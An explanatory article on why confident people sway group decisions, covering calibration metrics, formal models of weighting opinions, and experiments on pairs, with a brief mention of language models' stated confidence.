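# Why confident people sway group decisions, and whether people trust an AI system's stated confidence too much

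## What confidence, competence and calibration mean

People who decide something together have to judge whose opinion to trust, and they often assume that the more confident speaker is better informed. Psychologists call this rule of thumb the confidence heuristic. It works as long as the more confident speakers do know more, but when they don't, a group can follow its most confident member into a mistake that a more hesitant member had already noticed.

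On January 13, 1982, Air Florida Flight 90 left Washington National Airport in a snowstorm with 79 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Air Florida, Inc., Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982) records that the plane took off with snow or ice still on it. The crew had also left the engines' anti-ice system off, so the gauges showed more thrust than the engines were producing. In the cockpit transcript reproduced by the aviation news site AVweb, the first officer looked at the instruments during the takeoff run and said, "That don't seem right, does it?" The captain answered, "Yes it is, there's eighty," reading off the airspeed. The first officer objected once more, then conceded that maybe it was right. About half a minute after lifting off, the plane stalled and struck a bridge over the Potomac, and 78 people died. The first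 officer had been right about the gauges, and investigators concluded that the captain still had enough time and runway to stop.

We can learn little about confidence from one accident. The captain also had the final authority, so we can't tell from the tape whether the first officer yielded to the captain's certainty or to his rank, and nobody had recorded how often either man was right about engine readings. Researchers have tried to separate such factors to learn whether confident people get more say than their accuracy justifies. A second question is whether people respond the same way to the confidence stated by language models, the AI systems that write text and answer questions. Answering either question clearly requires defining confidence, competence and calibration.

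### Three meanings of confidence

*When Confidence and Competence Collide* (Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2017), a study of an online geography game, lists three things that psychologists have measured as confidence: a person's estimate of their own performance, their certainty in a particular answer, and their view of how they rank against others. A person can be wrong about one of these without being wrong about the others, and *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) gives each error its own name.

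A student who thinks she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, when she got three, has overestimated her performance. If she believes her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision is harder to see because it concerns how narrow a range of answers a person considers likely. To test for it, a researcher can ask people many questions, such as the length of the Nile, and have them answer each with a range that they are 90% sure contains the truth. If the ranges contain the truth much less than 90% of the time, the people were too certain, whether their guesses ran high or low.

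A common way of asking about confidence doesn't distinguish overestimating one's performance from being too certain. In Moore and Healy's example, respondents say whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then give a probability, from 50% to 100%, that they answered correctly. Someone whose probabilities are too high has made both errors, and no analysis of the replies can separate them. Asking people to estimate their score on a whole set of questions can separate the two. For example, a student who is quite sure she scored below five but actually scored seven was too certain and also underestimated her performance.

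Stated confidence is how sure a person or an AI system claims to be, in words or as a number, usually about one answer. A language model also has an internal confidence, which is the probability it computes for the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure it in two ways. For a multiple-choice question, they take the model's probabilities for the letters A to D as its next piece of text and rescale them to add up to one. For a short written answer, they ask the model whether the answer is true or false and take the probability it gives to "true". Users normally see neither figure and have to judge from the wording alone. In a made-up example that Steyvers and colleagues use to explain their method, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, while a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that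 the answer is correct at 0.95.

Competence is how often a person or system is right on the kind of question at hand. (Fu and colleagues mostly write "correctness" because "confidence" and "competence" sound alike.) A track record is the observed history of right and wrong answers. It is only a sample, so it can be a poor guide to competence. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time will get at least eight of ten questions right about one time in six.

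### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires the same at every level of confidence *p*:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A person's average confidence can match their average accuracy even when they are badly calibrated. Suppose someone states 90% confidence on half of the questions and gets 50% of those right, then states 50% confidence on the other half and gets 90% right. Their average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%. But overconfidence means being more confident than accurate, so this person is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second.

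Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call it sensitivity and warn that researchers often confuse it with calibration. They add that a single self-rating ("how good is your memory, from 1 to 10?") cannot separate the two. Separating them requires a confidence rating for each answer, as in this table of invented data for two people who each get seven of ten questions right.

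| Person | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Anna | 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Boris | 90% | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Boris | 100% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Real answers rarely repeat the same confidence often enough to check each value, so Guo and colleagues sort them into *M* bins of similar confidence. Within each bin they take the gap between accuracy and average confidence, and they average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all *n* answers:

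$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in bin *m*, and each row of the table can serve as a bin. Anna's ECE is 5/10 × |0.60 − 0.60| + 5/10 × |0.80 − 0.80| = 0, which is perfect. Boris's is 4/10 × |0.25 − 0.90| + 6/10 × |1.00 − 1.00| = 0.26. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so an ECE of 0.26 could come from too little confidence or too much. Boris is overconfident, since his average confidence is 96% and his accuracy is 70%.

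Steyvers and colleagues measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means none, and anything below 0.5 means the person was more confident when wrong. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts a tie as zero, so a person who always says 70% would get an AUC of 0. The calculations below follow the usual convention of counting a tie as half a point, which correctly gives that person 0.5.

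Anna and Boris each have seven right answers and three wrong ones, which makes 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Anna's four right answers at 80% rank above her two wrong answers at 60%, for 8 points, and tie with her wrong answer at 80%, for half a point each, or 2 points. Her three right answers at 60% tie with her two wrong answers at 60%, for 3 points, and rank below her wrong answer at 80%, for none. Her AUC is 13/21, or 0.62. Boris's six right answers at 100% rank above all three of his wrong answers, for 18 points, and his one right answer at 90% ties with all three, for 1.5. His AUC is 19.5/21, or 0.93.

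So Anna is perfectly calibrated but not very good at knowing which of her answers are wrong. Boris is very good at knowing which of his are wrong, even though he is badly calibrated. Fleming and Lau describe a more extreme case, in which a person gets 60% of answers right and reports 90% confidence after every right answer and 80% after every wrong one. That person has an AUC of 1 and an ECE of 0.38.

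A listener who knows Boris's track record can learn that his answers are right when he says 100% and probably wrong when he says 90%. Guo and colleagues describe a statistical version of this correction, histogram binning, which replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy observed there. A listener who doesn't know the track record can't make the correction. If Boris says 90% and Anna says 80%, the confidence heuristic favours Boris, even though his answers at that level are right a quarter of the time and hers are right four times in five. Anna has a different weakness, which is that relabelling her numbers can't separate her right answers at 60% from her wrong ones at 60%.

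Neither the ECE nor the AUC measures competence. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020), a machine-learning paper, notes that a classifier which guesses at random among equally common categories can have an ECE close to zero and very low accuracy. Similarly, a person who guesses on four-option questions and says "25%" each time is well calibrated but usually wrong. The AUC does not depend on whether someone's ratings run high or low overall, as *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains, but it does depend on how hard the task is. Fleming and Lau show why with an extreme case, in which someone who performs at chance is right only by luck and so can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones. It is therefore fair to compare two sources' discrimination only when they are about equally competent, which is why Anna and Boris both got seven.

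### What over-weighting is measured against

A group over-weights an opinion when it gives the opinion more influence on the decision than the accuracy of its source justifies. Researchers have judged how much influence is justified in different ways.

The simplest is to compare members who were equally accurate. Fu and colleagues measure a member's influence by how close the group's answer ends up to that member's own first answer, relative to a teammate's:

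$$\text{influence of 1 over 2} = \frac{\text{distance from 2's answer to the group's}}{\text{distance from 2's answer} + \text{distance from 1's answer}}$$

If two people estimate the size of a crowd at 100 and 200 and agree on 130, the first has an influence of 70/(70 + 30) = 0.7, where 0.5 would be an even split. If the more confident of two equally accurate members repeatedly has an influence above 0.5, accuracy on those questions cannot be the reason. But two people can be equally accurate on one question without being equally competent, and the members do not know at the time who is right. If confident people are right more often in general, it can be sensible to give their estimates more weight, though this will sometimes look undeserved afterwards.

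Another approach is to calculate the weights that would have made the group most accurate and compare them with the weights it actually used. This meets the objection, but it requires deciding what the group could have known. An analyst with a hundred past answers from each member can find weights that people who met an hour ago could not, so those people may fall well short of the ideal even if they made good use of everything they knew.

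Another approach is to measure how much accuracy the group lost. Fu and colleagues use a measure they call synergy, which is the average error of the members' own answers minus the error of the team's answer, divided by the members' average error. If two players are 100 km and 300 km from the truth and their team ends up 250 km away, synergy is (200 − 250)/200 = −0.25, so the team did worse than its average member. The result depends on the baseline, and the same team looks even worse compared with its better player. A loss also doesn't identify its own cause, since people who share a false belief can be wrong together without anyone having too much influence.

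A study can find over-weighting by one of these standards and miss it by another. Suppose two people make equally accurate numerical estimates, their errors are independent and average zero, and each person's average squared error is 1. If the group weights the two estimates equally, its average squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If it gives the more confident person 70% of the weight, its average squared error is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Three researchers could correctly report different things about this second group. One who compares equally accurate members will report that the more confident member had more influence. One who computes the best weights will report that the group was less accurate than it could have been. One who compares the group with its average member will report that the discussion helped, since 0.58 is well below 1.

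With an AI system, the person usually makes the final decision, so researchers speak of reliance (acting on advice) and over-reliance (accepting wrong advice). Over-reliance is easier to count than over-weighting, but it is not the same thing. Suppose someone would get 60 of 100 questions right alone, and accepts every answer from a system that gets 95 right. They over-rely five times but get 35 more questions right than they would have alone. They trust the system too much only if its stated confidence could have helped them identify the five wrong answers.

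## Formal models of how much weight a confident opinion deserves

Thomas and McFadyen (1995) used game theory to propose the confidence heuristic for people who want the same outcome but know different amounts about how to reach it. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends choosing a restaurant. One has heard from her sister that the Thai place is much better than the Italian one, and the other knows nothing about either. Both would rather eat together at the worse restaurant than miss out on the meal. If she sounds sure and he doesn't, it makes sense for him to go along with her, even if she never mentions her sister.

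### Following the surer speaker

Thomas and McFadyen (1995) assume that people express confidence in proportion to how certain their evidence makes them, and that listeners find a confident claim more persuasive than a tentative one. According to Pulford and colleagues, Thomas and McFadyen proved that pairs who behave this way reliably reach the best joint decision.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose two friends each get 2 points if they eat together at the better restaurant, 1 if they eat together at the worse one, and 0 if they go to different places. Each evening, one friend has a tip that is right 90% of the time, and the other has a hunch that is right 55% of the time. Each friend is equally likely to have the tip. If both act on their own evidence, they go to different restaurants on 46% of evenings and average 1.04 points each. If the same friend always decides, they always eat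 together, but that friend has only the hunch half the time, so they average 1.73. If they follow whoever sounds surer, they always act on the tip and average 1.90. No other way of using the two opinions would find the better restaurant more often, because a 55% hunch is never strong enough to overrule a 90% tip.

Neither friend can gain by breaking the arrangement. A friend who goes elsewhere eats alone, and one who exaggerates a hunch lowers the average for both to 1.55. Stating confidence honestly therefore benefits the speaker as well as the listener.

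The model suits decisions where people can't easily put their evidence into words, such as whether a face matches a sketch. If the friend mentions her sister's report, the other person can judge the report and doesn't need to rely as much on her tone. Pulford and colleagues note that on questions with a demonstrable answer, a good argument can win even when the speaker doesn't sound very sure.

Sharing interests matters more. A used-car dealer knows more about the car than his customer does, but he profits if the customer overrates it. His confidence then depends on his profit instead of his evidence, so the first assumption fails and the customer should not defer. People can also mislead by appearing less confident than they are. In an experiment reported in *Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions*, two players earned 30 each if both chose the right shape, but if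 only one chose it, that player earned 60. The better-informed player opened with a wrong answer on 6% of trials and held back the right one at first on 31%. Since people with good evidence usually speak first, holding back made these players look less sure than they were.

In Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), people told a rival how well they thought they had done on an IQ test before a contest over the scores. Men overstated their confidence when they benefited from scaring the rival off, and both men and women understated it when they benefited from luring the rival in. A listener who always discounts a rival's stated confidence would be wrong when the rival is understating it.

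Shared interests don't protect people from sincere overconfidence. If the friend with the hunch honestly feels surer than the friend with the tip, both will follow the hunch and average 1.55, just as if one had bluffed. Exaggerating to the same degree does no harm, because the two friends only need to know which of them is surer. But knowing that is no longer enough once several people have to combine their opinions.

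### Adding log-odds

The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before anyone speaks. Suppose also that the speakers' errors are independent, so that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. Then by Bayes' rule each person who backs A multiplies the odds of A by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is that person's chance of being right, and each person who backs B divides them by the same quantity. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

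$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_{i\text{ says A}} w_i - \sum_{i\text{ says B}} w_i, \qquad w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts, Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no rule for deciding between two answers is more accurate than weighting each vote by the voter's reliability and choosing the answer with the larger total. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight because their support for one answer is evidence for the other.

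Suppose Ann says A and is 70% sure, while Ben says B and is 95% sure. A listener who takes both at face value gives Ann a weight of ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 and Ben a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Dividing Ben's odds of 19 by Ann's odds of 2.33 gives odds of 8.1 for B, which makes B 89% likely.

But suppose Ann is right 70% of the time, as she claims, and Ben only 60% of the time. Ben's weight falls to log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, less than half of Ann's, so the listener should choose A. We can check this by counting. Over 100 two-option questions, both are right on 42, both are wrong on 12, Ann alone is right on 28, and Ben alone is right on 18. Ann is therefore right on 28 of the 46 questions where they disagree, or 61%. A listener who always follows Ben because he sounds surer gets 60 of the 100 questions right, instead of the 70 they would get right by following Ann.

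*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that with two people of known competence, the best decision rule is right exactly as often as the better of the two. Ben's opinion therefore can't improve the choice, but it does help in judging how far to trust Ann's answer, which is right 78% of the time when he agrees and 61% when he doesn't. In a larger group, his vote can change the decision. Two independent people with his record have a combined weight of 0.81, just short of Ann's 0.85, but three would outvote her.

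These calculations assume Ben is right 60% of the time whenever he says 95%. If he says 95% on only some questions and gets 80% of those right, his overall record understates how reliable he is on them. His weight on those questions should be log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, which makes B the better choice, with a 63% chance of being right. As with Boris, the listener needs to know how often Ben is right when he sounds this sure. If that figure is above 70%, the listener should choose Ben's answer over Ann's, even if his stated 95% is an exaggeration.

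*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* puts stated confidence into the log-odds formula. This gives the right weights if everyone is calibrated, but it is very sensitive to exaggeration near the top of the scale. Moving from 95% to 99% adds 1.65 to a speaker's weight, as much as the vote of an independent person who is right 84% of the time. A speaker who claims 100% gets infinite weight and outvotes any number of people who claim less.

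Short track records have a similar problem. Someone who has answered five out of five questions correctly would get infinite weight if the listener took their competence to be 100%, but five answers are too few to justify that. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* shows that a listener can solve this by starting with a prior belief about competence and updating it on the track record. For example, if the listener at first considers every competence from 0 to 1 equally likely, five right answers out of five should raise the estimate to 6/7, which gives a weight of 1.79.

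With enough past cases, a computer can learn how to correct each teammate's confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* does this with logistic regression, which fits a multiplier for each teammate's confidence, whether the teammate is a person or a machine. The multiplier reflects both accuracy and calibration, so a teammate like Ben would get a small one. Strangers have to rely on perceived competence, but the log-odds rule is optimal when it uses true competences, as *Towards Group Learning* (2022) explains.

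The other weak point is the assumption that people's errors are independent. If two people who are each right 70% of the time agree and their errors are independent, their answer is 84% likely to be right. If both got it from the same newspaper, it is still only 70% likely to be right. *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders* calls updating under this assumption "naive" because it ignores correlations between the opinions people hear.

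### When a pair beats its better member

In 2010, Bahrami and colleagues proposed a model of two people making a visual judgment together. A faint target appears in either the first or the second of two brief displays, and the pair must say which. Each person's impression *x* is the true difference *c* between the displays plus random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A positive *x* points to the second display and a negative *x* to the first. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* (Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel, 2021) defines a person's sensitivity *s* as 1/(σ√(2π)), so halving σ doubles the sensitivity.

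Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, explain that the model's main assumption is that each person communicates a single number, the ratio *x*/σ. Its sign gives the person's choice and its size gives their confidence. The pair adds the two ratios and chooses the option indicated by the sign of the total.

Each ratio has mean *c*/σ and a standard deviation of 1, because dividing by σ rescales the noise. The total of two independent ratios therefore has mean *c*/σ₁ + *c*/σ₂ and standard deviation √2. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation shows that the pair behaves like one person whose 1/σ is (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2. Since sensitivity is proportional to 1/σ,

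$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If person 1 is the more sensitive, the pair does better than that person alone only if (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 is greater than *s*₁, which rearranges to

$$\frac{s_2}{s_1} > \sqrt{2}-1 \approx 0.41$$

If the stronger member has a sensitivity of 1 and the partner has 0.8, the pair's sensitivity is 1.8/√2 = 1.27, so discussion helps. If the partner has only 0.2, the pair's sensitivity is 1.2/√2 = 0.85, and the stronger member would do better alone. The table shows the corresponding accuracies for a target that the stronger member gets right 84% of the time.

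| Sensitivities | Stronger alone | Weaker alone | Toss a coin when they disagree | Add the ratios | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.8 | 84% | 79% | 81% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 and 0.2 | 84% | 58% | 71% | 80% | 85% |

The last column comes from an earlier model by Sorkin and colleagues, in which the members communicate the impression and its noise separately. They can then give more weight to the less noisy impression, and the pair's sensitivity is √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never lower than the better member's. Communicating only the ratio barely lowers the first pair's sensitivity, but it lowers the second pair's enough to make discussion harmful. The unequal pairs that Bahrami and colleagues tested did about as badly as the ratio model predicts.

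The loss has the same source as the listener's mistake about Ben. In the second pair, the stronger member is right 88% of the time when reporting a ratio of exactly 1, but the weaker member is right only 60% of the time when reporting the same ratio. Adding the ratios treats the two reports as equal. If the members reported calibrated probabilities for a target of this known strength and added their log-odds, they would reach the 85% in the last column. *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), the paper that introduced the ratio model, describes such pairs as "Bayes optimal" if they communicate their confidence accurately. They are optimal in the sense that they make the best use of the ratios, but the ratios leave out how noisy each person's vision is.

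So confidence can mislead a pair even when neither member exaggerates it. The weaker member may honestly report how clear a target looked, without knowing that they often think they see one clearly when none is there.

### Confidence that follows consensus

Both the log-odds rule and the pair model treat people's errors as independent, but Koriat's self-consistency model drops that assumption. According to Koriat's *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), a person facing a two-option question draws a handful of clues from memory or from looking, and chooses the answer that most of them favour. The more the clues agree, the more confident the person is. People with similar experience draw on much the same clues, so the answer that most people choose is also the one they choose most confidently. On this account, confidence reflects how widely an answer is shared, and is a guide to accuracy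 only because the clues usually point to the right answer.

Suppose 70% of the clues in the pool favour one answer, and each person samples five. About 84% of people will choose the favoured answer, and on average 77% of their clues will support it. The other 16% will choose differently because they drew an unrepresentative sample, and on average only 64% of their clues will support their choice. If two people adopt the answer of whichever one has the more one-sided clues, and toss a coin when they disagree but their clues are equally one-sided, they will choose the favoured answer 90% of the time.

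None of these figures depends on whether the popular answer is true. When it is, following the more confident member of a pair raises accuracy from 84% to 90%. But people who don't know the capital of Australia may all recall that Sydney is its largest and most famous city, which points them to the wrong answer. On a misleading question like this, if the clues are as lopsided as before, individuals are right 16% of the time and the more confident member of a pair is right 10% of the time. The less confident member is right 23% of the time, so following that person would be better. Koriat reports this reversal in both simulated and real pairs.

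The confidence heuristic can still improve accuracy overall. In the example, if one question in ten is misleading, individuals average 77% and pairs who follow the more confident member average 82%. The heuristic lowers average accuracy only if more than half the questions are misleading. But people can't tell from their own confidence which kind of question they are facing, and on a misleading question, asking others with the same background will usually make them surer of the wrong answer. A good track record doesn't solve this either, because someone may have earned it on ordinary questions.

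When a question misleads a group, discussion could in principle correct the error if one member can prove the right answer. Koriat cites work by Trouche and colleagues in which people adopted correct answers to reasoning problems even when the person arguing for those answers had been less confident. Proving an answer is harder when the question is which of two crooked lines is longer, since neither person can offer much beyond how the lines look.

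### What overconfidence gains the speaker

This section has so far treated overconfidence as an error that makes the group less accurate. In their status account, Anderson and colleagues argue that it might persist anyway because it benefits the overconfident person. Members of a group want to give influence to whoever is most competent, but they can't observe competence directly, so they rely on signs of it, such as confidence. An overconfident person therefore looks more competent than they are, and gains standing that the group would otherwise have given to someone else.

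This can happen even if everyone in the group wants the right answer. Members may also want to be respected, and there their interests conflict, because one member can rise in rank only if another falls. The explanation does not require anyone to lie. Charness and colleagues suggest that the motive behind overstated confidence may be unconscious, and someone who sincerely overestimates their own ability is not lying when they sound confident.

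An obvious reply is that overconfident people should eventually get caught. Pulford and colleagues cite evidence that advisers become less persuasive once feedback shows that they were overconfident. How much this deters people depends on how often anyone checks. Suppose a speaker can gain *G* in standing by claiming certainty, is right with probability *p*, and loses *L* if the group finds out that the claim was wrong. If the group finds out about a fraction *e* of wrong claims, then exaggerating pays whenever

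$$G > (1-p)\,e\,L$$

Ben is right 60% of the time, so (1 − *p*) is 0.4. If half of his mistakes come to light, the penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter him. It would have to be more than twenty times the gain to deter someone who is right 90% of the time. The risk of exposure therefore gives less competent people a higher expected penalty for confident claims, and this difference can keep confidence informative.

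Bluffing can persist even when sounding confident lowers an incompetent speaker's payoff more than a competent speaker's. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* analyses a courtship game with a similar structure, in which sending a signal of quality lowers a low-quality male's payoff more than a high-quality male's. In the speaker's version of the game, a listener gets 2 for accepting a competent speaker, 0 for accepting an incompetent one and 1 for declining. The speaker gets 2 if accepted and 1 if not, minus whatever is lost by sending the signal. In one equilibrium, competent speakers always sound confident, incompetent ones sometimes do, and listeners accept some of the confident claims.

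Listeners will mix in this way only if accepting and declining have the same expected payoff, which requires exactly half of the confident claims to come from competent speakers. If one speaker in five is competent, a quarter of the others must be bluffing. A larger penalty reduces that share only if it exceeds everything a bluffer could gain by being accepted. Below that point, it only allows listeners to accept confident claims more often. If nobody ever learns who was right, *e* is zero and an incompetent speaker loses nothing by bluffing. Everyone may as well sound certain, so listeners can learn nothing about competence from confidence.

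## Experiments on pairs who must reach a joint decision

Partners in most of these experiments work together on the same question, so they have little reason to bluff. That makes it easier to see how well people use each other's honest confidence. Two partners who disagree also have no majority to follow, so they need another way to decide.

### What talking adds

*Optimally interacting minds* reports four experiments with the visual task behind the ratio model. Two displays each showed a ring of six striped patches for 85 milliseconds, and one patch in one display had slightly more contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained that patch, and then the two shared their choices. If they disagreed, they talked until they agreed. They then learned the right answer.

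In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members were about equally good at the task did better together than their better member did alone. The partners can't have just tossed a coin when they disagreed, or always deferred to the better of the two, because either method could at most equal the better member's performance. A later study, *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, reports similar gains: younger pairs were on average 1.13 times as sensitive as their better member, and older pairs 1.25 times.

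Two further experiments separated the effects of talking and feedback. In one, 14 pairs shared their choices and learned the correct answers but could not talk. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide for both. These pairs did no better than their better member. In the other, 11 pairs talked but never learned the answers, and they beat their better member. So the gain came from what partners told each other about the current question, and didn't depend on knowing who had been right before.

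To create mismatched pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on randomly chosen trials. On those trials, 11 pairs did no better on average than the partner with the clear view. Where one partner had less than about 40% of the other's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the better partner. According to a straight line fitted to all the results from this experiment, a pair does as well as its better partner when the weaker one has 43% of the other's sensitivity, close to the 41% that the ratio model predicts.

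The partner with the noisy display therefore had more influence than their accuracy justified. But the test was hard, because the noise came and went without warning and neither partner could build a track record. The researchers also inferred confidence from their model instead of asking partners how confident they were. They could not rule out that partners conveyed both what they saw and how reliable it was, and then combined the two badly, although they never heard a pair do this.

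### Following the surer partner without talking

If partners benefit only by sharing their confidence, choosing the surer partner's answer should produce the same benefit without any conversation. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this by having 38 people do the same visual task alone and rate their confidence in each answer. Because some people give high ratings out of habit, he rescaled the ratings to give everyone the same average and spread. He matched people of similar accuracy into 19 "virtual pairs" and took the surer member's answer on each trial.

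The more confident answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. The gain was small, but it appeared in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person and taking the most confident of the three answers raised accuracy to 71.9%. Koriat found the same pattern when people judged which of two European countries had the larger area or population.

He then used tasks with many misleading questions, which most people get wrong. People judged which of two crooked lines was longer, or which of two shapes had the larger area. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The "better member" is the one who did better on the task as a whole.

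| Questions | Better member | Weaker member | Surer answer | Less sure answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, ordinary | 81.6% | 80.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, misleading | 25.0% | 26.3% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, ordinary | 83.3% | 84.6% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes, misleading | 28.1% | 24.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

On misleading questions, following the surer member was worse than consistently following either one. The Psychologist reports that Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel asked whether any cues could help people recognise such questions in advance and follow the less sure member instead.

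Koriat also had people do the line and shape tasks twice, a week apart, and took whichever answer each person had been surer of. On ordinary questions this raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 81.2% to 82.5%. A second opinion helps more when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes, and two answers from the same person were strongly correlated (0.63), while answers from two different people were almost unrelated (0.02).

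Real partners follow confidence less strictly than the computer did. In 2015, Koriat had 40 pairs of students compare crooked lines, first separately and then together. When partners disagreed and one was surer, the pair adopted the surer partner's answer 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a second experiment, 40 pairs judged geographical statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which is false although most people think it is true. These pairs adopted the surer partner's answer 65% of the time.

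Even so, discussion improved accuracy on ordinary questions and reduced it on misleading ones, in both cases by more than taking the more confident partner's answer did. Something besides confidence must have contributed, and Koriat suggests it was the arguments partners exchanged. One student, for example, counted the segments in each line, which sounds like evidence even though a line with more segments can be shorter.

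Talking also made partners surer of their mistakes. When pairs gave a wrong joint answer to a misleading line question, their average confidence rose from 72% before the discussion to 80% after it. But Koriat made half of the line questions misleading, so we can't infer from the experiment how often discussion does this harm in ordinary life.

### When one partner has better evidence

Unlike Koriat, who showed both partners the same lines or statements, Pulford and colleagues gave one partner much better evidence than the other, to see whether that person would sound surer and win the other over. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to find a suspect among nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture, the kind police make from a witness's description, which they could describe to their partner but not show. One composite looked a lot like the suspect, and the other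 didn't look much like anyone in the photographs. The partners took turns getting the good composite, in random order.

They could talk for up to two minutes before each wrote down an answer. Each earned 40p if both chose the suspect, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people.

The partner with strong evidence prevailed on 60.94% of trials and the partner with weak evidence on 31.92%. On the rest, they chose different faces. In a pilot study, people working alone had picked the suspect 73% of the time with a good composite and 7% of the time with a poor one. If partners had chosen at those rates without talking, both would have picked the suspect on only about 5% of trials. Talking also made students with the good composite somewhat less likely to pick the suspect. They did so 66% of the time, compared with 73% for people working alone in the pilot.

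The figure of 31.92% probably overstates how often the partner with the poor composite persuaded the other. Pulford and colleagues counted every agreement on an innocent face as such a case. But people with a good composite chose an innocent face 27% of the time when working alone, so some of them may have talked their partners into the mistake.

The second experiment used a simpler judgment. Eighty-two students decided which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. The partner with strong evidence saw a third shape close in size to one of the two, while the partner with weak evidence saw one midway between them. This time the partner with strong evidence prevailed on 85.77% of trials and the partner with weak evidence on 7.93%. Students had less to say about sizes than about ears and hairstyles, and spent more of the conversation on how sure they were. This fits the idea that people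 rely on confidence most when reasons are hard to put into words.

The pilot study for the shapes also shows that people don't need to be well calibrated for this to work. People with weak evidence were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing, yet their average confidence was above 70%. People with strong evidence were right 91% of the time, and were 88% sure when they were right. Those with weak evidence were badly overconfident, but they were still less sure than those with strong evidence.

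In the third experiment, 78 students judged the same kind of shapes. Some pairs talked face to face, and others typed to each other on Slack from separate rooms. Pairs followed the strong evidence on 84.83% of trials and the weak evidence on 9.62%, with no significant difference between talking and typing. Partners could evidently work out who knew more without hearing or seeing each other, although with only 39 pairs the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

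Who answers first is one clue that remains in typed messages. The partner with strong evidence was the first to name an answer on 73.03% of trials. Students who named an answer first more often also persuaded their partners more often, with a correlation of 0.40 when their evidence was strong and 0.43 when it was weak. Speaking first without giving an answer, often by asking something like "So which one do you think?", had no significant relation to persuasion.

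The correlation for weak evidence suggests that a poorly informed person could mislead a partner just by answering quickly. But Pulford and colleagues didn't control who answered first, so something else may have made the same people both quick and persuasive. Students with more dominant personalities also persuaded their partners more often when their evidence was weak, but dominance made no significant difference when it was strong.

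All three experiments are evidence that the confidence heuristic works when confidence reflects better information. In each, one partner knew more, both wanted the same answer, and the better-informed partner was usually surer and more persuasive. The experiments don't show what happens when the surer partner has the worse evidence. Pulford and colleagues also asked about confidence only after each discussion, by which time persuasion might have made an initially unsure partner surer.

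### Giving unequal partners an equal say

Because Pulford and colleagues alternated the good evidence between partners, their students had no reason to treat one partner as the better judge overall. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) studied pairs in which one partner was better. They gave pairs in Denmark, Iran and China a visual task and worked out from people's choices how much weight they gave to their partner's opinion. Partners gave each other nearly equal weight, however large the difference in competence, even after explicit feedback about the difference and even when they could earn money by being accurate as a pair.

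Mahmoodi and colleagues call this equality bias. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* explains that the better partner gives too much weight to the worse partner's opinion, and the worse partner gives too little to the better one's. Trusting oneself more doesn't solve the problem. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which testosterone made both partners more self-centred. This corrected the better partner's error but increased the worse partner's, and the pair benefited less from working together.

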